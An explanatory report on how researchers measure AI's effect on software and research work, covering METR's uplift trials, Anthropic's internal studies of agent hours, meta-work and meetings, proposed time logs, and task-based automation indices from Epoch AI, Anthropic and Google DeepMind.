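| From August 2025, original developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
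| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include the possibility of no effect. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) nevertheless think that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that the trial could no longer measure by how much.

The main reason is that many developers had stopped wanting to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without it, so the trial lost the people who expected most from AI. Of those who took part, 30–50% told METR that they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. One developer completed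 none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

Leaving a single task out of the trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI but two with it. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI makes the developer nearly twice as fast. If the developer leaves out the long task, the trial will find no difference. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the speedup. It expects the bias to be limited, since most developers and tasks were unaffected, but the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI.

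The times had also become less reliable. In early 2025 developers seldom waited long for AI. By the second trial, some were handing a task to an agent and working on something unrelated until it finished. A developer might spend five minutes writing instructions, let the agent run for 40 minutes, and then spend 15 minutes checking the result. They could report either 60 minutes or 20 to METR. If the task would have taken an hour by hand, AI would appear to have saved no time in the first case and to have made the developer three times as fast in the second.

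Screen recordings would only partly solve this, because they show which window is in front, not which task the person is thinking about. Random assignment doesn't solve it either, because a developer may do one task by hand while an agent works on another, so the hours of the two tasks overlap.

METR listed several other ways to continue. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to follow the rules. METR could also assign people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody could then hold back awkward tasks, but even more people would refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. METR also listed combining questionnaires with time-use studies and giving everyone the same task.

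### One task and eight hours of attention

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of the last of these designs, by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud. Participants had to make a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further, run as fast as possible. Each had eight hours of active human time and was randomly assigned one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

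The design avoids the problems of the second trial. Everyone can use AI, so people who dislike working without it have no reason to refuse to take part. Participants can't withhold tasks. What someone does during a long run doesn't matter, because only active time counts.

The result covers only one task, which Owen's interviewees would have called performance engineering. The task suits an experiment well because anyone can time the script. Choosing a research question, or working out why a model gives odd answers, can't be scored this way. METR published the pilot as a research note, its format for unpolished work that has had less review. The 1.8 figure is better evidence that the method can work than that Fable 5 nearly doubles the speed of research.

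The pilot also had no group working without AI, so it compares the two models but doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI. If, for example, Opus 4.6 had made people 1.5 times as fast as working by hand on this task, Fable 5 would have made them 2.7 times as fast.

People who reach the same result in 4.4 hours instead of eight don't necessarily get 1.8 times as much done in a full day. Suppose the script takes 60 minutes to run at first, and people with the older model get it down to 20 minutes by the end of the day. People with Fable 5 reach 20 minutes in 4.4 hours, but by then they have found the easy savings, and the rest of the day only brings it down to 18. They worked 1.8 times as fast, but their final script takes only 10% less time to run. The gap between these two numbers depends on how hard further improvement is, so it could be very different for another task.

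Leaving out machine time can also make a model look better than it is, because a researcher who can't continue without the result still loses the hours the agent spends running.

Fable 5 also appears in a study of everyday programming. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used a 19-day suspension of Fable 5 and five model upgrades in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to test whether better models lead to more finished work. The upgrades raised benchmark scores by 5 to 18 points, but there was no visible increase in the work that developers kept. The share of their proposed code changes that failed automated checks also barely changed (up 0.3 percentage points, interval −1.4 to +2.0).

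Both results could be right. The field study measured how much work developers did but not how many hours they spent on it, so they might have finished the same amount in less time and spent the rest of the day on something else. An ordinary day may also contain few tasks hard enough for the better model to matter, whereas people can keep improving a training script for as long as they have ideas. A log of active time during the suspension would have helped distinguish these explanations.

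More tasks would make the fixed-task method more convincing. A LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, suggests using 50 tasks that take a person with AI an hour each on average, and estimates that testing each new model would cost roughly $10,000. Using experts in AI research might cost ten times as much. The post also recommends giving each task to two or three engineers and swapping engineers between tasks. Without swapping, a fast engineer could make a model look good, and anyone who repeated a task with a newer model would already know the solution.

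Some developers in the second trial said AI changed which tasks they chose, and even a large set of fixed tasks can't measure that effect. A note by METR, *Task Substitution and Uplift*, distinguishes the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks and the change in the value of the work. For example, a researcher might once have spent an eight-hour day building one experiment. With AI, this takes four hours, and the researcher spends the other four making four interactive charts, each of which would have taken six hours by hand.

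In this example, the experiment used to take eight hours and now takes four, a speed-up of 2. The researcher spends the other four hours making four charts that would each have taken six hours before, so the day now contains 32 hours of work by the old standard, a speed-up of 4. But nobody made these charts when they took six hours each, and if each is worth a twentieth as much as the experiment, the day's work is only 1.2 times as valuable as before. A time log would show four hours on the experiment and four on the charts, but not how much the change was worth.

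METR has also studied logs of its own work. In a February 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from the organisation's technical staff to estimate an upper limit on the productivity gain from agents. Transcripts are easy to collect, and collecting them doesn't require anyone to stop using AI. But they cover only the work that people chose to give to agents, which is probably where agents help most, so studying the rest of the day requires another kind of record.

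### Tracking researchers' time inside AI companies

Chan and colleagues, most of them at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, recommend that AI companies keep such a record. Their list of ways to measure the automation of AI research includes how researchers allocate their time, along with headcount, spending, staff surveys and the use of computing power.

They want the figures for two purposes. One is to see how far AI has taken over research work, which benchmark scores don't show directly. If researchers at a company spent 40% of their time writing and debugging code last year and 10% this year, agents have probably taken over much of that work, unless the company has hired other people to do it.

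The other purpose is to see whether people still oversee the work. Automation could free researchers to check it more carefully, or they could use the time to develop more capable models and lose their detailed knowledge of the code. Suppose a team reviews code for 20 hours a week, and a year later it reviews for only ten while its agents write twice as much. Each line then gets a quarter as much human review time. This might be dangerous, or the team might have good automated checks, and it's impossible to tell which from the hours alone. Chan and colleagues accept that no single measure is enough and recommend interpreting several together. In this case, a count of the faults that review missed would help.

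The proposal lists time allocation among the easiest starting points for tracking oversight. For tracking the extent of automation, it says measuring time allocation takes somewhat more effort than counting staff or computing power, which a company can largely take from its existing records. It calls for non-profits and other third parties to build the time-tracking software. If several companies used the same program, they would at least define activities such as debugging the same way.

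Some of this data would be sensitive. Hours by project could show competitors a company's priorities, and in a team of three, people could infer a lot about each member from an average. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share results for some measures only with outside auditors or key government officials, to protect commercial secrets or individual privacy. They do not include time allocation among the measures they single out as promising for confidential reports to governments.

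METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how an auditor can work with secret evidence. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and said it aimed to withhold what could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Companies could report shares of researchers' time through the same process, probably with fewer deletions, because a company can publish "25% reviewing code" without revealing what the code does.

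Tracking software misses work done away from the desk, and people may change their habits once they know they are being tracked. If managers treat hours spent on review as a sign of slow work, staff will have an incentive to log fewer of them. This is a reason to keep the records from anyone who decides on pay.

### A log for one person and five agents

Any such software needs a rule for simultaneous work. Suppose Ines, the research engineer from the earlier example, now supervises five coding agents, each running its own experiment. If she timed each experiment from her first instruction until she had checked the result, the five times could add up to 35 hours in an eight-hour day.

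A workable log would keep Ines's time separate from the agents' time. Her record allows only one activity at a time, and its entries must add up to her working day. Each entry has a start, an end, an activity and the experiment it was for. The agents' records can overlap, and at any moment an agent is running, stopped until Ines responds, or without a task.

Software can fill in the agents' records by itself. It can also draft hers from the window in front, and she spends a few minutes correcting the draft before she goes home. One day might look like this:

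| Ines's activity | Minutes | Share of her day |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing agents | 72 | 15% |
| Reading and checking their work | 168 | 35% |
| Her own coding and debugging | 48 | 10% |
| Planning and reading papers | 72 | 15% |
| Meetings and messages | 96 | 20% |
| Waiting with nothing else to do | 24 | 5% |

Over the same eight hours, the agents run for 22 hours in total, wait 13 hours for Ines to decide or check something, and have no task for five. The 35 hours of running and waiting take four hours of her active time, the sum of the first two rows. The agents wait for her far longer than she waits for them. Faster agents would mostly add to the work she has to check, while a better way of checking could speed up all five experiments.

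A few rules cover the awkward cases. If Ines checks one experiment while four agents run, all of that time counts towards the experiment she is checking. Time spent reading a paper that is useful for all five experiments goes under "shared", because dividing it by five would be guesswork. Time she spends recalling what an experiment was about counts towards that experiment, and the software counts how often she switches between experiments. If she looks at a result on her phone for three minutes at ten in the evening, that counts as three minutes of work, even if the agent runs until morning.

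The window in front can't show whether she is checking a result or already planning the next experiment. The software could therefore ask her at six random moments a day what she is doing, with one tap to answer. If the true share of an activity is $p$ and there are $n$ independent answers, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For the 35% of her time that Ines spends on checking, a week of her answers ($n = 30$) gives a 95% margin of error of about ±17 percentage points, which is too wide to be of much use. Ten people over four weeks give 1,200 answers, which would reduce the margin to just under three points if the answers were independent. The actual margin is somewhat wider because answers from the same person tend to be alike.

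To protect privacy, window titles and screen contents can stay on each person's computer, and the company needs only totals for groups of ten or more. That is also about the size at which answers to the random questions become accurate enough to correct the software's guesses. Somebody would still have to run a comparison like METR's to find out how much faster the agents make Ines, but they could use the same log to count the active hours.

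## How coding agents changed the working week at Anthropic

Anthropic has published two studies of how AI changed its own employees' work, one with data from August 2025 and one with data from October 2026. In the first, staff said they spent slightly less time on most kinds of task and produced much more. By the time of the second, agents ran for several hours for every hour an employee worked, and employees spent a growing part of their work managing them. The evidence on the working week comes from surveys, usage logs and calendars that each cover only part of it, because neither study used a time diary.

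### Slightly less time, much more output

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and an automated analysis of 200,000 Claude Code transcripts. Of the survey respondents, 68 answered posts on internal message channels and 64 answered direct messages sent to 207 people on 20 teams. Anthropic acknowledges that people with strong opinions about Claude, good or bad, may have been more likely to respond.

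Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* was not anonymous and starts with the respondent's name, so some people may have described their employer's product too favourably. It also includes a question on whether the respondent's role is research, engineering or a mixture, but the published survey results combine all respondents. Only the transcripts give separate figures for research teams.

Of the respondents, 55% used Claude every day for debugging, 42% for understanding existing code and 37% for building new features. Fewer used it daily for high-level design and planning, which people tended to do themselves. Staff were therefore handing over much of the work that Owen's interviewees had described as slow. However, the percentages don't measure how much of that work Claude did, since someone who asks it about one error message each morning counts as a daily user.

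The pre-training team, which helps train Claude, used Claude Code mainly to build new features (54.6% of its use in August 2025), and much of this was running extra experiments. The alignment and safety team and the post-training team used it more than other teams did to build visual interfaces, often to display their data. So researchers used the agent partly to do research they would otherwise have skipped, not only to work faster.

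In the survey, people reported spending a little less time in total on nearly every kind of task and producing considerably more. Suppose an engineer used to spend ten hours a week fixing ten bugs and now spends nine hours fixing 15. The time per bug has fallen from 60 minutes to 36, but debugging still takes up nearly as much of the week. Most of this change would not show up in the time shares that Chan and colleagues want companies to track.

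Although the average saving was small, many people saved a lot of time and others spent significantly more on tasks they did with Claude. Some of those who spent more time had to clean up Claude's code or work out how it functioned, since they hadn't written it. Others chose to spend longer because they now persisted with problems they would once have given up on.

Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, and estimated that 27% of the work they did with it would not have happened otherwise. If both figures are shares of working hours, this extra work took up about 16% of the week, or more than six hours out of 40. It included dashboards, documentation, small repairs to untidy code and exploratory work. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to the same problem. Anthropic could not tell how people spent the time they saved on tasks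 they already did.

Between February and August 2025, the longest chain of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 actions per transcript to 21.2, while the number of messages from the person fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Yet more than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Each instruction now led to more work that they had to check. One person estimated that their job had shifted by 70% or more towards reviewing and revising code.

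### Six agent hours for every staff hour

A year later, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) relied much less on self-reports. It combined employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, message patterns, calendars and hiring evaluations with interviews of 17 employees. Its best-known finding is that by August 2026, agent hours outnumbered employee hours 6 to 1.

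Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, explains how the researchers counted agents' hours. They included only interactive sessions, which an employee runs directly. They counted the time a model spent generating text or using a tool, such as a program that tests code, but not waits of more than 30 minutes. If an agent handed parts of its task to subagents, the total includes all their hours. For staff hours, the researchers multiplied the number of employees by 40 hours a week.

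Suppose Ines, the research engineer in the earlier examples, asks an agent to try ten ways of finding duplicate web pages. It starts ten subagents, and each works for an hour. That adds at least ten agent hours, although she spent five minutes on the instruction and only an hour has passed. If one subagent spends 20 minutes of its hour waiting for a test program to finish, those minutes count too. Agent hours are therefore closer to the total elapsed time across agents than to a person's active time. Six agent hours may contain far more or far less work than a person does in six hours.

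A ratio of 6 to 1 gives the average employee 240 agent hours a week, as if six agents ran throughout the working day. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, or 760 hours a week per person, which is more than four agents running day and night. The company-wide figure is therefore a poor guide to either group. If a fifth of the staff worked in research, for example, everyone else would average only

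$$\frac{6 - 0.2 \times 19}{0.8} = 2.75$$

agent hours per staff hour. The research organisation presumably includes managers and research engineers as well as scientists, so even 19 to 1 is an average over different jobs.

The ratios assume a 40-hour week, so they are too high if people work longer. With a 50-hour week, 6 to 1 becomes 4.8 to 1, and 19 to 1 becomes about 15 to 1. But the count also leaves out agents that nobody directs, which lowers the ratios. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, directed and undirected agents together first passed staff hours in March 2026. Five months later, directed agents alone had reached six times the staff's hours.

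### Agents that wait and output nobody can read

Agents in the study spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). At that average, an agent in an hour-long session works for 12 minutes and waits for 48. An agent twice as fast would shorten the session by six minutes, while a person who replied twice as fast would shorten it by 24. This is why Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck for agent output.

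In METR's screen recordings from early 2025, developers spent 4% of their time waiting for AI. The two figures have different denominators (a person's time and a session), but they suggest that agents now do most of the waiting, rather than people. Faster agents would produce this change even if people replied as quickly as before. If an agent works on a task for 48 minutes and then waits 48 minutes for a reply, it spends half of the session waiting. If the work takes only 12 minutes, the same delay makes up 80% of the session.

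A high waiting share isn't necessarily a problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the company. Leaving an agent idle may do almost no harm, and someone may have left it waiting because its question was no longer interesting. The delay matters when other work depends on the answer, but agents are bad at signalling when it does. One engineer compared them to children who need a juice box opened and make it sound as urgent as a bleeding finger. Someone with ten agents has to spend time checking how urgent each request is, even when the answer can wait until tomorrow.

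Wilmers and colleagues also calculated how long people would need to read everything their agents wrote. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The calculation assumes 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so for $n$ tokens the reading time in hours is

$$\frac{0.75\,n}{250 \times 60} = \frac{n}{20{,}000}.$$

Hochstein gives the results for a week's output in four parts of the company. The word counts in the last column follow from the assumed reading speed.

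| Staff | Hours of reading per person | Share of a 40-hour week | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 180,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 390,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 645,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 6.4 million |

For non-technical employees as a whole, reading everything their agents write would take 20 hours a week, or half their working time. This figure is based on how much the agents write, and nobody recorded how much of it people read. An engineer who spent 16 hours a week reading would get through less than 4% of what their agents write.

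The estimate is also rough for engineers and researchers, whom the study groups together here. Their agents write a lot of code, which people rarely read at 250 words a minute. At half that speed, the 424 hours would become 848. But people have little reason to read much of an agent's output in full, such as progress messages and abandoned attempts. The important measure is how long they need to check the results well enough to rely on them, which depends on the task. An engineer can test in seconds whether a program has become faster, while a researcher may have to read hundreds of a model's answers to see whether an experiment measured the right thing.

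### Managing agents as a job of its own

Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of their agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", and its share of interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% to 22%. It includes writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning and reviewing agents' work, building dashboards to monitor them, and documenting ways of working. Employees have written agents to sort other agents' requests, given agents performance reviews, and set up one agent to check another's output.

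To measure meta-work, the researchers used an automatic classifier to label a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries as either meta-work or work on the task itself. If Ines asks an agent to remove duplicate pages and corrects its mistakes, the session counts as ordinary work. It would count as meta-work if she were writing a guide so that future agents won't confuse navigation menus with duplicate text. The 22% therefore leaves out much of what most people would call supervision, because instructing an agent on a real task and checking the result count as part of the task.

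The 22% is a share of sessions, so it doesn't measure time either. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) misreports it, stating that employees spend "about 22% of their time" managing agents. Someone with 50 sessions a week would have 11 meta-work sessions. If each took ten minutes of attention, they would take just under two hours in total, or 5% of a 40-hour week. If each took an hour, they would take more than a quarter of the week. A dashboard can take days to build or minutes to ask for, so session counts are a very loose guide to hours.

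The increase since the previous year is more reliable than the level, because the researchers used the same definition in both years. Differences between departments are less certain. Infrastructure had the highest share, at 29%, but if only 100 of the 2,000 summaries came from that department, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. The classifier may also mislabel one-line summaries, since "review the plan for the evaluation" could describe either doing the research or managing an agent that does it.

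Meta-work could take up less of the week for researchers than for infrastructure staff, whose job was already to build systems for other people. It could also take up more, because the research organisation uses many more agent hours per person. A time log that recorded instructing, checking and building tools separately would settle this.

### More meetings

The median Anthropic employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, even as agents took over more of the coding. The company had roughly tripled in size and hired many people for non-technical jobs, which explains part of the increase. But meeting time also rose by 16% among technical individual contributors, the engineers and researchers who don't manage anyone.

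The 16% rise is relative to an unknown starting point, so it doesn't show what share of working time is involved. If such a person had spent 12% of a 40-hour week on communication and meetings, as the Microsoft developers did in 2024, the rise would add about three-quarters of an hour and bring the share to 14%. That would be a noticeable change, but much smaller than the changes in what agents do.

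Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers now do more strategic work, which they have to discuss. When an agent can build any of three designs by tomorrow, the team has to choose one much sooner than before. But the company's growth could also explain the increase, since people in a larger company have more colleagues to coordinate with, and the data don't separate the two explanations.

A third possibility is that the staff have become more senior, but the shift is too small to explain much. The junior share of technical employees fell from 21% in early 2025 to 14%, and senior people tend to have more meetings. If juniors spent four hours a week in meetings and everyone else six, that shift would raise the average from 5.58 hours to 5.72, or by 2.5%.

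The study used staff calendars, which show planned meetings but don't record conversations at a desk. In the 2025 interviews, some employees said they talked to colleagues less because they now took their questions to Claude first, and one sent Claude 80–90% of them. About half of the interviewees noticed no change in how their teams worked together. By 2026, according to the study, staff discouraged unlogged meetings and private messages because agents and colleagues couldn't see what happened in them. If people now schedule conversations they used to have informally, calendars would show more time in meetings even if people spent no more time talking.

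### What staff believe they gain

In August 2025, the 132 engineers and researchers thought on average that Claude made them 50% more productive, compared with 20% a year earlier. Anthropic's March 2026 poll of 130 research staff gave a fourfold median, which the company considers somewhat too high. The two polls can't be combined into a trend because their questions differed, and the first gives an average for engineers and researchers together while the second gives a median for research staff only.

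METR criticized an earlier staff survey of this kind, about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had cited the survey in its February 2026 risk report as part of an argument that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the answers provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

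METR's remaining objection, that people are poorly calibrated about how much AI helps them, applies at least as much to the March poll. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers' estimates of how long their tasks would have taken without AI were about 50% too high. If Anthropic's researchers made the same error, their fourfold gain would be about 2.7-fold. There is no reason to expect exactly the same error from different people using much better tools, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on a judgement that nobody can check directly.

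Sample size is a smaller concern for the March poll. With 130 answers, chance is unlikely to shift the median much, and asking more people wouldn't help if most of them made the same mistake. The 2025 questionnaire's answer options were too coarse. It offered bands of 20 percentage points for the share of work that had involved AI a year earlier, so people who remembered 21% and 39% had to tick the same box. The question also covered "Claude/other AI tools", but Anthropic presents the average of 28% as use of Claude.

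Anthropic's defence in the 2025 study was that METR had found AI least useful in large, complicated projects that depend on unwritten knowledge, and that Anthropic's staff avoided giving Claude such tasks. If they choose tasks well, their gains could be real even though METR's developers lost time. This is a good reason to expect larger gains at Anthropic, but it isn't evidence that staff can estimate those gains accurately, since they could choose suitable tasks and still exaggerate how long the work would have taken by hand.

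Records of output avoid this problem. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who took up agents with 74 who hadn't, month by month, and found a large rise in the amount of code the first group added. But they acknowledge that the timing wasn't random, since engineers chose when to start. An engineer who first uses agents heavily in the month when a big coding project begins would have written more code that month anyway. They also found no difference between agents' and people's code in how often someone later deleted or reversed it, which is some reassurance that the extra code wasn't worse. This doesn't show that the company needed the extra code, and for researchers the amount of code is an especially indirect measure of what they achieved.

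Lorica notes that METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 also used staff surveys, but combined them with about 15 interviews, staffing and computing figures, and test results from released and unreleased models. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent research from accelerating further over the following year. This can be true even if human attention limits what agents produce, as the earlier finding suggests. Agents may need to wait less often as they improve, or a team may get more value from the same attention by choosing better experiments.

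### How far Anthropic's week resembles anyone else's

Anthropic says in its 2025 study that the findings probably don't generalise to other organisations. Its engineers get the newest Claude models early, and many are enthusiasts. By 2026 it had also reorganised much of its work around agents. Wilmers and colleagues think this makes the company a possible "leading indicator" of what will happen elsewhere. Bot Mutiny reports that several outside researchers quoted in the *Guardian* questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, since it appeared shortly before Anthropic's expected share listing. They can't rerun the analysis because the underlying data are not public.

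There is some evidence from other companies, though much of it also comes from Anthropic. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), three of the same researchers conducted 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often required them to reorganise people's roles. Similarly, about a third of the managers of machine learning teams at Anthropic said in April 2026 that they had hired fewer people because of AI, compared with a fifth of those who managed software engineers. However, the interviews covered only Anthropic's customers, so they were unlikely to include businesses that had tried AI and given up.

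In a separate analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic puts average use at 20 hours a week. That would be half of a 40-hour week if it were all active work, but two sessions running side by side for ten hours could also add up to 20. The developers studied in *ParallelPilot* also often ran several agents at once, so the practice is not unique to Anthropic. The size of the gain may be unique, since the median answers in METR's May 2026 survey of technical workers were well below fourfold. Part of the difference may be that METR asked people about the value of their work, while Anthropic asked about output in its poll.

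Anthropic's figures don't show how researchers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind spend their time, because researchers there use different tools and may work under different rules about what an agent can do alone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that such companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee their agents and how they divide up their computing power. These three measures would allow some comparisons, but they don't include hours of staff time. Two companies could report the same amount of AI-led research even if staff at one spent far more of the week checking it than staff at the other.

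## Lists of research tasks and ratings of how far AI does them

The usual way to measure how much of its research a company has handed to AI is to list the research tasks and rate how much of each one AI does. Anthropic's best-known figure of this kind is that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. A task list doesn't include hours unless someone adds them, so the 26% is not necessarily a share of researchers' working hours.

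### Fifteen tasks for a whole occupation

O\*NET OnLine has no entry for researchers at companies that develop frontier AI. The closest is *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, which covers 40,300 US employees with a median salary of $140,910 in 2024. At least six of its 15 tasks are management, including budgets, staffing decisions and the daily operations of departments. Another is maintaining a computer network. None of the 15 mentions running an experiment, debugging a program, or reading or writing a paper.

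The first task, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software," would cover almost everything that Ines, the research engineer in the earlier examples, did about duplicate web pages, and most of what her colleagues did that week. If AI took over half of this work, a reader could not tell from the list which parts.

Some entries also combine several jobs. The network task covers maintaining hardware and software, directing security and monitoring the network for faults. Software can monitor a network but can't replace a broken cable, so a single rating for the whole entry would describe neither job well.

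The US Department of Labor, which runs O\*NET, has workers or experts in each occupation rate the importance of its tasks from 1 to 5 and their frequency in seven steps, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". Neither scale measures how long a task takes. If a researcher checks her training runs eight times a day for three minutes each time, and debugs twice a week for five hours each time, the checks take two hours of a five-day week and the debugging takes ten. The checks still get the higher frequency rating.

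O\*NET's questions about working conditions have the same limit. Everyone who answered for this occupation used email every day, and 69% had face-to-face discussions every day, but the answers don't show how long they spent on either.

Epoch AI considers these task descriptions far too vague for tracking automation, but doesn't blame O\*NET. The database covers about 1,000 jobs across the US economy, and its designers could hardly have described a job this small, new and fast-changing in detail.

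### Epoch AI's sixty tasks

Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho published Epoch AI's alternative in June 2026. They compiled over sixty tasks from existing literature and their own brainstorming, and grouped them into six categories that follow the research cycle, much like the workflow in Owen's 2024 interviews. They decided against organising the list by stage of model development, such as pretraining and post-training, because a task like writing experiment code would have appeared several times and some tasks would not have fitted into any stage.

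They split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They divided work that needs research taste especially finely, because people disagree about how soon AI will have that taste. One example is deciding whether to scale up a particular method of post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from large amounts of text.

The fourth category, "Run", for example, covers carrying out training runs and operating finished models. This work might start with a benchmark and all its supporting software and produce a set of final results. Its three branches are monitoring runs, keeping the hardware of large clusters working, and keeping the service that answers users' requests reliable. Monitoring runs means watching training and evaluation in progress, catching problems as they appear, and correcting the run.

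Ines did all three when she restarted her failed training run, and software like ByteDance's can already do much of this alone. If the run had continued but its progress chart had looked odd, she would have had to decide whether something was broken or the model was learning in an unexpected way, which takes some knowledge of the experiment's purpose. Under Epoch AI's rule, restarting a run and interpreting an odd chart should be separate tasks if AI is likely to master one well before the other.

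Denain, Kwon and Ho gave every task on the list a rating for how far they thought current AI automates it:

| Rating | Name | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works as before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Does most of the driving and reviews everything |
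| 3 | Collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The scale describes who does the work, so it doesn't measure time saved. At level 4 a person still supervises, which may take five minutes or most of a day. AI at level 2 might save more time than AI at level 4 if it speeds up the slowest part of a long task.

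The list could also be used for better measurements than these ratings. Epoch AI suggests surveying researchers about how much AI helps with each task, or sorting a company's logs of AI use by task. Asking the same researchers how many hours they spend on each task would show what share of their time it takes, which the list doesn't include. But with over sixty tasks, their estimates would probably add up to more hours than they work, as often happens when people estimate many activities one by one.

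### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic applied Epoch AI's levels to its own work. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company built its Anthropic R&D automation index. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and extracted about 15,000 tasks involved in developing models. It arranged these into a tree with 542 entries, 378 of them at the most detailed level. The tree has roughly six times as many entries as Epoch AI's list has tasks.

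Claude then investigated how people at the company did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model used the findings to assign a level from 0 to 5.

In Anthropic's published results for August, Claude led about 26% of the measured work, and over 90% was at the level of collaboration or above. None was fully autonomous. Subtracting the first figure from the second puts more than 64% at level 3, where people still direct closely and make the decisions. In less than 10% of the work, AI only assisted or did less.

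A task can also count as "led" by AI, level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, without the AI making consequential decisions such as which direction research should take. If Ines asks Claude to compare two training methods and it writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result for her approval, Claude has led the task even though Ines chose the question. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), by contrast, describes the shift from collaborating to leading as AI making more consequential decisions, such as the direction of research.

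凤凰网 gives the 26% as a share of research and development work and mentions no weighting by hours. The procedure, as described, samples tasks without recording how long they took, so the figure can't be treated as a share of working time. It would mean about 98 entries if each of the 378 detailed entries counted equally, or about 3,900 tasks if each of the 15,000 sampled tasks did. Those 3,900 tasks could belong to far fewer than 98 entries if Claude led the most common kinds.

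In its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude across the economy, Anthropic used explicit weights to estimate how much of each occupation Claude can perform. It weighted the tasks Claude covers by how often Claude succeeds at them and how important they are to the job. This is better than a plain count for judging how exposed a job is to AI, but it also doesn't measure how much time each task takes.

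Claude led less than 1% of the tasks in February, six months before the August measurement. This share can rise steeply even if Claude's role changes little in most tasks, because it counts only tasks that have reached level 4. Suppose that, of 100 tasks in February, one was at level 4, 89 were at level 3 and ten were at level 2. If 25 of the level 3 tasks had moved to level 4 by August and nothing else had changed, the share that Claude led would have risen from 1% to 26%, while the average rating would have risen from 2.91 to 3.16. The average is crude, since nobody knows whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. Publishing the share of tasks at every level for both months would show the change more fully.

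### Google's count of code changes

Google DeepMind measured AI's contribution by code changes. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on AI that improves itself, AI had completed 91.3% of the lab's internal code changes as of September 2026. But only 11.9% of changes counted as fully autonomous, and the rest needed people to set the direction, correct the AI repeatedly or rewrite central parts of the code.

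If both percentages refer to the same set of changes, people wrote 8.7% of them, AI wrote 79.4% with substantial human involvement, and AI wrote the other 11.9% more or less alone. A reader who saw only that AI wrote 91.3% would think automation was nearly complete, and one who saw only that people were substantially involved in 88.1% might think it had barely started.

The last two groups are separated by the number of human instructions, regardless of how long they took to write. A change was fully autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of instruction. Suppose Ines spends an hour writing a two-page description of an experiment, and an agent gets the code right on its first attempt. That change would count as autonomous. If she then spent two minutes sending four short messages asking the agent to rename columns in a table, the renaming would count as needing a human.

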